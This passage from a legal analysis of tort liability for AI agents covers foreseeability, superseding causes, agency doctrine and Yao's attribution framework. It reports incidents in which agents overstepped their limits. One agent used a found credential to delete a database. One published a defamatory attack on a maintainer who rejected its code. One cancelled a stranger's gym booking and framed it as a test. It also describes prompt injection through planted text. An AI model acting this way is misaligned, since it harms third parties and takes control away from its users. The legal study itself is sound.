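| Description | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
| --- | --- |
| Something went wrong with a computer | Yes, but so could anyone |
| An agent destroyed data that nobody had asked it to delete | Yes |
| An agent without the necessary permission used a credential it had found elsewhere | Yes, at least since the PocketOS incident of April 2026 |
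| On its 41st tool call, the agent opened an old invoice, copied a key from it and erased this database | No |

Abungu expects plaintiffs to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the specific chain of events. Courts have heard this argument many times in cases that don't involve AI. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), a driver had left his taxi unlocked in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took it for a joyride. The one driving nodded off, hit the car in front, drove onto the sidewalk to get away, and hit Snell. Her lawyers described the risk as theft followed by dangerous driving, while the taxi company's lawyers emphasized that the teenager had driven onto the sidewalk deliberately. The jury found that the taxi driver's carelessness was a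 proximate cause of Snell's injuries, but also that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created. The court held that these findings contradicted each other and ordered a new trial.

Courts usually treat harm as foreseeable if it is of a familiar kind, even if it came about in an unusual way. Abungu cites a nineteenth-century case, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable. On that approach, the fact that an AI agent caused harm at its 41st tool call would not by itself make the harm unforeseeable.

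The objection to a general description is that, at the top of the table, everything is foreseeable and the test excludes no one. Courts reject that extreme. In an opinion reproduced by Hall Approved, a Florida appeal court held that the first wrongdoer is not necessarily liable for a "remotely or possibly foreseeable" injury once another cause intervenes. The harm-within-the-risk test helps to choose among the middle rows, because the right description is the one that explains why the defendant should have acted differently.

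The formula for breach from earlier can show this. A precaution usually protects against several kinds of harm, so a defendant who omits it is careless if

*B* < *P*₁*L*₁ + *P*₂*L*₂ + …

where each *P* is now the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of one kind of harm. The harms within the scope of liability are those whose terms are large enough to be a reason for taking the precaution. Suppose the deployer failed to confine the agent to the tenant folders. The main reason for confining it is that an agent with wider access may destroy other people's files, which might be worth $50 a run. A technician's broken ankle would add a tiny fraction of a cent. "Something went wrong" is too vague to recommend any particular precaution, and the number of the tool call adds nothing to the case for this one.

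To apply the formula, jurors have to decide whether "destroying files" and "destroying files with a stray credential" are one kind of harm or two, and the Restatement has no rule for that.

### Abungu's argument about who made the agent unpredictable

Abungu's article is aimed at developers who rely on the bottom row of the table. Its central term, "abstraction choices", refers to engineering decisions, not to the choice among descriptions of the harm.

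1. Developers will argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular injury, because an agent's workings are opaque and it acts without supervision.
2. Both features come from choices the developers made. Engineers specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave the rest out. A developer who picks a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, over a simple decision tree gains accuracy and gives up a readable explanation. A developer who uses reinforcement learning specifies a reward and lets the model find its own way of earning it.
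3. Developers make these choices for the sake of accuracy, efficiency and commercial success.
4. A defendant should not benefit from an obstacle of its own making. Courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where the defendant's conduct left the plaintiff without evidence.
5. Courts should therefore relax foreseeability where it would stop injured people from having their claims heard.

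Abungu proposes that judges, when deciding duty, treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have followed the Restatement (Third) in removing foreseeability from duty. But Abungu cites a survey by Jonathan Cardi that found most state courts still consider it there, often by examining the details of the plaintiff's own injury, and gives New York as an example. In such a state, a judge could dismiss a claim because nobody could have predicted the exact failure, and no jury would consider whether the developer had been careful. Under Abungu's proposal, if a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moved a heart patient down the list and the patient died, the family could establish duty without showing that the scheduling error was predictable. They would still have to prove breach and proximate cause.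 Abungu would leave the law on those two elements unchanged because juries already look at the facts of each case.

The second premise is the one most open to challenge. Abungu answers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to these systems by arguing that developers could reduce it with different design choices, and answers the appeal to industry practice by noting that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Both replies are fair, but no decision tree can read a lease and work out when the tenancy ended, so the realistic alternative to an opaque model for a tool-using agent is often no agent at all. The premise is stronger when applied to autonomy, because developers and deployers choose how many steps an agent takes before somebody checks, and a confirmation screen adds little burden.

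The claim that proximate cause needs no reform also has a gap. Abungu lists an "unexpected chain of events" among the reasons a plaintiff can lose at that stage, and a developer would plead exactly that about the 41st tool call. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would address this by having courts find proximate cause whenever the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Proximate cause seems the better place for the rule, at least in states that have already removed foreseeability from duty.

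Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so as it stands it would not help the bookkeepers. They would not need it in a state that follows the Restatement on duty, but they might need it in New York.

### The case against treating AI as special

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar result on foreseeability without changing the doctrine. Herbosch criticizes "technological exceptionalism", the belief that some technologies are so disruptive that they need new law. Herbosch thinks legal writers exaggerate how unpredictable AI is and attribute to current systems traits that only an artificial general intelligence would have. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. Current systems perform specific tasks, so their likely harms, such as wrong analyses from an analysis tool or collisions by a self-driving car, are easy to list. Someone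 who relies on an agent knowing that it sometimes errs is taking a risk, and a court can ask whether the risk was reasonable, as it does when a doctor recommends an operation.

Herbosch concedes that "strong" AI might cause kinds of harm that nobody could predict, and that increasing autonomy might blur the line. That concession applies more widely now than it did in 2025. An agent with a file system, a browser and an e-mail account can delete or leak data, commit fraud or, as in the breaches of summer 2026, break into other organisations' systems. Still, an agent can do harm only through the access it has or can get. A deployer can draft a fairly complete list of foreseeable harms by reviewing the permissions it grants and checking what the agent could open with any credentials it can reach.

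Mukherjee and Chang (2026) take the opposite view in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They argue that agents' behaviour is partly random, changes with the user's input and adapts to new contexts, so nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution from the machine's. They would replace the causation inquiry with strict liability or no-fault schemes. The re-runs described earlier weaken the premise that the contributions can't be reliably separated, provided the log survives. To decide scope of liability, a court also needs to know only what kind of harm occurred and whether the risk of that kind of harm made the defendant's conduct careless, so it doesn't have to separate the contributions.

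### What a developer can foresee and what a user can

The same failure looks very different to someone who sees thousands of runs and someone who sees one. Take the invented figure from earlier, in which one unattended clear-out in 2,000 destroys a stranger's database. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one such loss in *n* clear-outs is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

A manager who orders one clear-out a month has a 0.6 percent chance of causing a loss in a year. A deployer whose customers order 2,000 a year has a 63 percent chance. A developer whose model carries out 20,000 a year should expect about ten losses and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none. Herbosch makes the general point that errors are unavoidable if people use a system often enough. The developer can be nearly certain that strangers will lose databases, without knowing which strangers or when, while the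 manager knows very little about the run that is about to start.

When a loss is nearly certain, the developer can no longer call it unforeseeable. That alone does not make the developer careless, just as car makers are not careless merely because they know that people will die in their cars. The question is then whether a precaution was worth its cost. An expected loss of $50 a run comes to $1 million over 20,000 runs, so if $300,000 of further training would halve the rate of deletions, it would save $500,000. The manager could not carry out that training or justify paying for it.

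Published tests and earlier incidents change what each party should have known. As Abungu notes, courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and try to avoid hindsight. After Kim and colleagues' tests, the developer of Gemini 2.5 Flash could hardly claim that redirection by planted text was unforeseeable. After PocketOS, any developer or deployer should expect that an agent might use a stray credential to get around a missing permission. A reasonable property manager would read an on-screen warning that the agent may delete files outside the folder, but would not read benchmarks. Herbosch would increase a deployer's duty as the developer discloses more about the agent's limits, which gives developers a reason to be frank. However, Herbosch warns that people stop paying attention when they see too many warnings.

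A developer cannot avoid responsibility by declining to test, because what it "should have known" includes what reasonable testing would have revealed. In practice, though, the bookkeepers would have to prove what those tests would have shown, which is harder when the developer never ran them and has no results to disclose.

### When somebody else's act comes in between

Judges once tended to blame only the last wrongdoer. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn. If another motorist then carelessly pushed the victim's stopped car onto the tracks, the motorist's act was a superseding cause, and the train driver was not liable even if the horn would have saved the victim.

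The Restatement (Second), which many courts still use, takes a more flexible approach. Section 442 lists six factors for deciding whether an intervening force is a superseding cause: whether it caused a different kind of harm, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant created, whether it came from a third person's act or failure to act, whether that act was itself wrongful towards the victim, and how blameworthy the act was. Brister (2006), concurring in *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc* in the Texas Supreme Court, called these factors "broad and rather amorphous". The sections after 442 give firmer rules.

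| Section | What came in between | Effect on the first wrongdoer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 442A | A force whose intervention the carelessness made foreseeably more likely | Still liable |
| 442B | Any force that brought about the very harm the carelessness threatened | Still liable, unless a third person caused the harm on purpose and it lay outside the risk |
| 443 to 446 | A normal consequence of the situation, such as an attempt to avert the danger | Still liable |
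| 447 | Another person's negligence | Still liable if the defendant should have realised that someone might act this way, if the act was not highly extraordinary, or if it was a normal consequence and not extraordinarily careless |
| 448 | A deliberate tort or crime for which the carelessness created an opportunity | Not liable, unless the defendant should have realised that the opportunity might arise and that someone might use it |
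| 449 | An act whose likelihood was one of the hazards that made the conduct careless | Still liable, even if the act was a crime |

Courts can read section 447 generously. Raker (2009), in *Pittway Corporation, et al. and The Ryland Group v. Stephon Collins*, considered a fire in a Maryland house where the smoke alarm ran on mains electricity and had no back-up battery. During a power cut, children lit candles in the basement, and one candle started a fire that killed two of them. The alarm's maker and the builder blamed a series of later wrongs, including unlawful building work by the landlords. The trial judge agreed that nobody could have foreseen so many acts of negligence over nine years. Maryland's highest court let the claims go ahead, holding that intervening negligence supersedes mainly when it is "unusual" and "extraordinary". The level of description matters here too, because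 a fire during a power cut is the obvious danger of an alarm that needs mains power, even though a nine-year series of blunders is hard to predict.

The rule in section 449 matters most for AI agents because so much can go wrong through someone else's crime. If a caretaker leaves the tenants' keys in the lobby and a burglar uses them, the caretaker cannot blame the burglar, since the risk of burglary is the reason not to leave them there. The Supreme Court of California approved the rule as worded in the first Restatement, which covers an act "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious" or criminal. Under New Jersey's model jury instructions, intervening causes do not relieve a defendant of liability if they were foreseeable or "normal incidents of the risk created". The instructions cite a 2020 case in which a bus company failed to drop a mentally disabled girl at her mother's home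 and someone sexually assaulted her. The trial judge ruled for the company because the assault was not foreseeable, but the appeal court reversed.

States differ on how much of the superseding cause doctrine they keep. Connecticut abolished it in 2003 for cases where the later act was merely negligent, because a jury can divide the loss between two careless people. In *Snell*, the Connecticut Supreme Court kept it for reckless and intentional acts, because a state statute forbids dividing the loss between a negligent defendant and a reckless one. Even then, the defence fails if the type of harm was within the risk the defendant created.

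Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) replaces these rules with the test in section 29. Whatever act or event intervened, the defendant is liable for harm that came from the risks that made the conduct careless. Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. An intervening crime therefore has no special status. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. The carmaker is not liable whether a malicious train driver runs the car down or a sinkhole swallows it, because neither is a risk that made the manufacturing careless.

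Goldberg and Zipursky object that this is not the law American courts apply. Courts generally recognise no duty to stop one person from harming another, and make exceptions only on limited grounds. A federal appeals court, for example, dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product terrorists had turned into a bomb. Herbosch relies on section 34 to predict that developers will seldom escape liability by blaming a careless deployer, so that prediction is only as reliable as the section's account of the law. The dispute matters more to developers than to deployers, because a developer whose general-purpose model is misused by a stranger looks something like the fertiliser manufacturer, while a deployer that left an agent with access to other people's data looks more like the taxi driver in *Snell*.

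European law is simpler for defective products. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the act of a third party that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

### A sequence of questions

A court can apply these rules to each defendant in the following order.

1. What did this defendant do carelessly, and what precaution would have avoided it?
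2. Which kinds of harm made that precaution worth taking, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time?
3. Was the actual harm one of those kinds, and was the victim among the people it threatened? If not, the defendant is not liable.
4. Did another person's act or an outside force come in between? If not, the defendant is liable.
5. Was the chance of such an act one of the things that made the defendant careless? If so, the defendant is liable, even if the act was a crime.
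6. If not, was the act extraordinary, or a deliberate wrong that the defendant had no reason to expect? If so, it is a superseding cause and the defendant is not liable. Otherwise the defendant is.

A court that follows section 34 can stop after the third question, because a careful answer to it already accounts for the intervening act, but a court that uses the Restatement (Second) needs all six.

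In version 3, for example, the bookkeepers might sue whoever left the credential in the unrelated file. Storing a live credential there was careless because anyone who opened the file could enter the storage service and copy or destroy what it held. The loss of the database is that kind of harm, and the service's customers are the people this carelessness put at risk. The danger was that someone or something would use the credential, whether a thief or, as happened here, an agent.

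## The user's instruction: requested harm and actions beyond the request

In all three versions of the running case, the manager only wanted to tidy a drive. Suppose instead that the manager has quarrelled with the bookkeepers and orders the agent to destroy their database. The manager is then liable for an intentional wrong, just as someone who breaks a window is liable whether they used a hammer or a drone. The bookkeepers may still want to sue the developer, whose model carried out the order and who probably has more money. The developer will reply that the manager's wrongdoing was the real cause.

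### When the user asks for the harm

A user's crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility if the developer was careless in failing to guard against that kind of crime. Developers train models to refuse malicious orders mainly because some users will give them. So if the bookkeepers can show that a reasonable developer would have trained the model to refuse this order, the manager's malice is no defence. It would be a defence if the developer's only failing had nothing to do with malicious orders, such as releasing a model that sometimes misreads dates and deletes recent files by mistake.

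The dispute is therefore mostly about breach, which depends heavily on how the request is worded. A user who orders the agent to destroy the bookkeepers' records out of revenge states a harmful purpose openly, and no honest customer needs a model that obeys such an order. But a manager who supplies a stolen password and asks the agent to delete "my old ledger" is lying, and a model could have stopped that deletion only if it also refused many honest requests.

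Factual cause is another obstacle. If the manager had the password and could easily have deleted the database without the model, a refusal would not have prevented the deletion. The bookkeepers have a stronger case against the developer if the model supplied a skill the manager lacked, such as by breaking into the storage service.

Under the corresponding rule in product liability law, a manufacturer must design reasonably against misuse it can foresee, but not against every foolish thing a buyer might do. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a bookshelf, and the bar breaks. The manufacturer need not design against that. Some states have put the rule in a statute. In Michigan, for example, a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Developers will find it hard to call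 hacking or fraud unforeseeable when their own terms of use forbid both, but the plaintiff must still show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

Courts are more hesitant to impose liability when the misuse is a violent crime, because there is generally no duty to stop one person from harming another. One exception covers special relationships, such as the one between a psychotherapist and a dangerous patient. A person can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone known to be likely to misuse it. A developer runs the model on its own servers and can close a user's account, so once someone has warned it about a particular user, it no longer looks much like a fertiliser manufacturer whose product ends up in a bomb.

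Current lawsuits over violence by chatbot users raise these questions, though they concern advice and encouragement rather than tool calls. In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, let a suit proceed against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one pending in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seeborg disagreed, partly because the two cases allege different harms, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. He did not decide whether the son's violence relieved OpenAI of liability.

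The same month, a California state judge kept a man's ChatGPT account blocked after a former girlfriend claimed he was using it to plan threats against her. The judge also ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This early protective order did not decide liability, but the case bears on the point about particular users because the parties disagree about when OpenAI learned of the danger. OpenAI says it suspended the account as soon as it heard, while the woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months.

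In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the suit over the suicide of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, it has pleaded "misuse", according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. These are a defendant's arguments, not court rulings.

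An earlier ruling, from May 2025, went further into product liability. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. This helps plaintiffs overcome one obstacle, but the user in *Garcia* was the victim, so the ruling did not address users who set out to hurt someone else.

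*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the sentencing in England of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen and received encouragement. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not consider whether Replika's maker was liable. Legislators may settle that question before judges do, since the White House has proposed limiting developers' liability for other people's unlawful use of their models.

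### When the agent chooses the harmful means

Most users ask for something lawful. When the agent chooses a harmful way to do it, the closest legal comparison for the user is a principal, someone who has another person act for them. A principal is legally responsible for some of what that person does, but not all of it.

In contracts, the principal is bound only by acts within the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably understands the principal to want. It can also have apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A homeowner who asks an estate agent only to find buyers has given no actual authority to sell, but if the homeowner tells a buyer that the estate agent can agree a price, the homeowner may have to honour that price.

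For torts, courts usually begin with the control test. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm is generally not liable if a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, because the homeowner ordered a roof and left the method to the firm, an independent contractor. The firm is liable even if it was not careless, because the roofer is its employee and it had the right to control how the roofer worked.

An employer's liability also covers only acts within the scope of employment. The employer remains liable if a driver crashes on a detour, such as leaving the delivery route to buy a sandwich, but not on a frolic, such as taking the van to the seaside for the weekend.

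These rules don't apply directly to a language model, which cannot agree to act for anybody. Yao proposes that courts use them by analogy to decide when a harmful step should still be attributed to the user.

### Yao's framework

Yao begins with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for people to act together. Each must intend that they act together, make plans that depend on the other's plans, adjust as the other acts, and stay committed. All of this must be common knowledge between them. Yao doesn't think AI agents meet these conditions. But agents imitate them well enough that users delegate as if to a competent partner and stop paying attention. Yao argues that the danger lies where the agent's actions differ from the user's plan.

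The framework has three types of interaction, one of which, collaboration, takes two forms.

| Interaction | Yao's example | Legal doctrine | Who should answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | A calculator or a search query | Ordinary rules on product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaboration: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | Arranging a speaking slot | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
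| Collaboration: a person carries out the agent's advice | A court brief citing invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, if the system disclosed its uncertainty; the developer may be liable if it did not |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour, followed by strict product liability | The developer |

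The court brief comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). New York lawyers filed it with judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending the opinions after others questioned whether they existed. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the system had marked the citations as unverified. If it had presented them as cases retrieved from a database, the developer might share the liability.

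To choose between the types, Yao would have a court look at the harmful step, not the whole incident, and put four questions to the interaction log:

1. Does the log contain a goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
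4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally consequential, harmful to third parties or outside the user's usual environment?

If the chain exists but nobody authorised the step, the control test applies. If there is no chain, or the agent has adopted a new ultimate aim, the step counts as drift. The answer about high-risk boundaries determines whether the system should have asked first, but does not affect the classification.

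Yao calls the resulting duty the "Reasonable Agent" standard, although it applies to developers. They must make the agent describe any high-risk action and wait for approval, and show sources and uncertainty when it gives advice. They must also have it check during long runs that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already request permission for some commands and network connections. Yao objects that these requests depend on technical risk, so an agent might need approval to run a script but not to promise somebody $30,000.

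This standard is attractive because a court can check whether a safeguard exists without judging the quality of a model's outputs. But a confirmation button proves little if users press it without reading, and Yao acknowledges that they may get used to pressing it. Yao also notes that nobody has yet compared the framework with court decisions.

### A sponsorship, an attack and a waiting list

Yao's first test comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

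Yao classes the sponsorship as collaboration because buying one is a way to get to Davos. A general request for access does not authorise a five-figure payment, so the fault would lie mainly with whoever built or deployed an agent that could promise one without a spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts at its own discretion.

That division is sensible, but tort law probably would not have decided the case. If the organisers had sued for the 24,000 francs, a court would have asked whether the agent had authority to commit Heyneman to a sponsorship. He had not asked for one, but by letting the agent write on his behalf he may have led the businessman to believe that it could agree to one. If Heyneman then sued the company that supplied the agent, the economic loss rule might well bar a tort claim, because his loss was purely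 financial and he had a contract with the company.

The second incident involves OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent that keeps its own memory and wakes on a schedule. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Willison (2026) describes how the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The post accused him of prejudice and used personal information that the agent had found online.

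Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's public activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that it published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but could not tell whether its operator had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way. The operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" and had run the agent on an isolated machine, switching between several AI models. It also reports that he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

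Yao treats the episode as collaboration that moved towards drift when the agent turned criticism into a personal attack. The second of the four questions makes that doubtful. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, the attack was a means to the operator's goal, and under Yao's rule it counts as collaboration with an unauthorised method. If the agent had instead adopted retaliation as a new aim, the attack counts as drift, and the developer faces strict liability. The choice between these readings has large consequences, but one can describe almost any act as a means to some earlier goal, just as one can make almost any harm foreseeable by describing it generally enough.

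The incident also makes the question about a human goal harder to answer, because an OpenClaw agent can edit SOUL.md, the file that holds its standing instructions. A sentence in that file could come from the operator or from an earlier run of the model. Shambaugh asked to see the file's history for this reason, and a court would need it too.

The operator could not shift responsibility to the deployer, because he had deployed the agent himself. He set up the machine, opened the accounts and chose the models. A private person suing for defamation in the United States must generally show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. Letting a program publish statements about named people without anyone reading them first seems negligent, even if the person running it never wanted an attack.

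The gym incident is the closest of the three to a tort against a stranger. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular class, and it used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and it removed the person who was first on the list.

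In a message quoted in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent presented the removal as a test and told Bird that he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the other customer back, and it replied that it couldn't. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the incident to 30 April 2026 and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which was also involved in the PocketOS deletion. The story warrants some caution because it depends heavily on Bird's account and he works for a company that sells AI products. Information Age found considerable public scepticism about it.

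If it happened as Bird describes, Yao's questions lead to a clear answer. Removing a rival from the queue served a human goal. The booking system accepted the command, but nobody had authorised the agent to cancel a stranger's place, and the agent could not undo the cancellation. The control test would therefore place liability on the developer or deployer. However, Bird ran the agent himself, and the database lists him as the deployer.

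Whether Bird was careless depends on what he knew by the time he made the second request. Asking to move up a waiting list is normally harmless, as when a customer asks at the front desk. But if he already knew that the agent had broken the booking limit, he knew that it would get around the gym's rules, and he was now asking for something that might disadvantage another customer. He wrote on his blog that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful", according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*. A user can learn from one bad run that an agent may go too far in trying to help.

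Experts disagreed about what else had gone wrong. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour. If he is right, a plaintiff could cite those models as safer alternatives, though Steinberger has an interest in blaming the model. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, pointed to OpenClaw's lack of strong guardrails and to a booking system that reportedly checked nothing.

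### Who is the contractor?

The analogy with contractors explains why the user might escape liability better than it explains why the developer should pay. When a roofer drops a tile, the roofing firm pays because its own worker did the damage. An AI agent can't pay, so Yao puts the developer in its place, comparing the developer to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. But a company that supplies ladders to roofers is liable for an accident only if the injured person proves that the ladder was defective or the supplier was careless. Even without the analogy, the bookkeepers would have to prove that the model was defective or the developer was careless.

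The control test could also support holding users liable. It depends on the *right* to control the work, even if the principal never uses it. A user can generally interrupt an agent, correct it halfway through or dictate every step, and the agent works in the user's accounts with the user's passwords. That looks more like employment than hiring a roofing firm, and an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer wasn't careless. A court that accepted this analogy might make users pay for a lot of harm that Yao wants developers to pay for.

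Frolic and detour fits even less well. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private purposes, whereas the gym agent pursued only Bird's. Employers generally remain liable for overzealous employees, even disobedient ones. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his bus across the road to block a rival's bus, which overturned. The company had expressly forbidden this, but it was liable because the driver was doing its business, though improperly. By that standard, the gym agent was well within the scope of its employment when it bumped a stranger from the queue.

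Yao's move from drift to strict liability is also uncertain. Courts usually have to weigh risks against benefits in design claims, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful. The four questions are more useful than the doctrines Yao attaches to them, because they cover facts a court needs even in an ordinary negligence case: what the user asked for, what the user allowed and whether anybody had a chance to stop the harmful step.

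### Careless delegation

Even people who hire independent contractors are responsible for their own carelessness. They may be liable for choosing somebody they should have known was incompetent, or for giving dangerous orders. Some work, such as digging a trench across a public footpath, is so likely to hurt others without special precautions that the person who commissions it remains liable if the contractor fails to take them.

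For users of AI agents, choosing carefully might mean not using an agent that has already ignored limits. A task that gives the agent access to other people's money, data or reputation is the counterpart of the trench. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, published advice the day after ABC News reported the gym incident. ASD (2026) told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. The advice doesn't bind an American court, but a plaintiff could use it to show what a careful person does.

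Krook would go further and make users strictly liable in criminal law for commonly known risks when an agent commits a crime to fulfil a lawful request. In tort, negligence already covers a user who ignores a well-known risk that was easy to avoid. Strict liability would also cover users who took every sensible precaution. Those users could reduce the risk further only by delegating less, while a developer could reduce it for everyone by retraining the model.

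When a user turns off confirmations, developers will emphasise that choice. Yao accepts that an informed and specific waiver can increase the user's share of fault or support a defence of assumption of risk. However, that defence applies only against the person who took the risk. It might defeat Heyneman's claim for his own lost money, but not the bookkeepers' claims, because they never agreed to let anybody's agent run unwatched. In their claims, the choice matters only as evidence that the user was careless.

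Switching off an agent's confirmation questions is sometimes reasonable. If the invented clear-out, with its expected loss of $50 a run, involves 400 deletions and the agent asks before each one, then at five seconds a question the manager spends 33 minutes, worth about $17 at $30 an hour. Few people would still be reading the questions by the three-hundredth. If the questions prevented one loss in ten, they would save only $5, so it would be reasonable to switch them off. But a single question before the agent deletes anything outside the tenant folders might cost a dollar and prevent nine losses in ten, saving $45. A manager who switched that question off would be careless, and so would a deployer who offered only one switch for both kinds of question.

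### The reckless order

Version 1 is simpler than these incidents because the agent followed the manager's order to delete everything on the shared drive without checking. The manager dictated both the result and the method, so under the control test the manager is responsible for the deletion, and no question of a frolic arises. The manager is also responsible under ordinary negligence, because a shared drive may well hold other people's files and a few minutes spent checking the folder list would have guarded against deleting them.

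The manager might be liable even without being careless. Conversion, the tort of taking or destroying another person's property, requires that the person intended to deal with the property, but not that they knew who owned it. Someone who burns a neighbour's chair thinking it is their own has converted it. The manager meant to destroy whatever was on the drive, and the running case treats the database as property.

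The deployer is probably liable as well. Guarding against hasty orders is one of the main reasons for confining an agent to the tenant folders, so the manager's haste is not a superseding cause. The bookkeepers should rely on the missing restriction rather than on a missing confirmation screen, because a manager who had just told the agent not to check might have clicked through the screen, in which case its absence made no difference.

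The developer is the hardest to hold liable, because a model that questions clear orders is less useful. The developer's liability depends on what the agent came across before it deleted the database. If the log shows that it came across a folder labelled with the bookkeepers' name, the bookkeepers can argue that a reasonable alternative model would have stopped to ask about it, whatever the manager had said about checking. If the database was in a file called "backup_07", the agent had no reason to ask, and the developer owes the bookkeepers nothing.

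## Injected content: responsibility when a third party redirects the agent

In version 2, the manager's request was harmless, and the agent deleted the database because an outsider had planted a line in a document. The outsider is liable for conversion, because deliberately getting a program to destroy somebody's database is conversion just as deleting it by hand would be. But the bookkeepers may never learn who planted the line, so they will seek compensation from the deployer, the developer and perhaps the manager, all of whom will argue that a criminal caused the harm.

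### What counts as injected content

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides everything an agent receives into two parts. The trusted part, *t*, is the user's request and the deployer's standing instructions. The untrusted part, *u*, is the documents, messages and tool results the agent works through. Text in *u* can supply facts and guidance on how to do the task, but it cannot by itself authorise a departure from *t*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker adds to *u* to cause such a departure.

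Injected content is a slightly wider term because it includes text that nobody planted, such as the old memo reading "everything in here can go". A court could call a passage injected content if the agent found it in material it was processing and acted on it as an order, and neither the user nor the deployer had authorised the resulting action.

False information can mislead an agent without giving it an order. Suppose a memo had mistakenly listed the database among a former tenant's files. The agent would have deleted it while following the manager's instruction, and a careful human assistant might have done the same. The bookkeepers could ask whether the memo's author was careless, or whether the agent should have checked who owned the file, but they could not blame the developer for a model that obeys documents. The same is true of a deliberate lie. An outsider who plants a false label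 to get the database deleted is as guilty as one who plants an order, but a model trained to ignore planted orders would still have been fooled.

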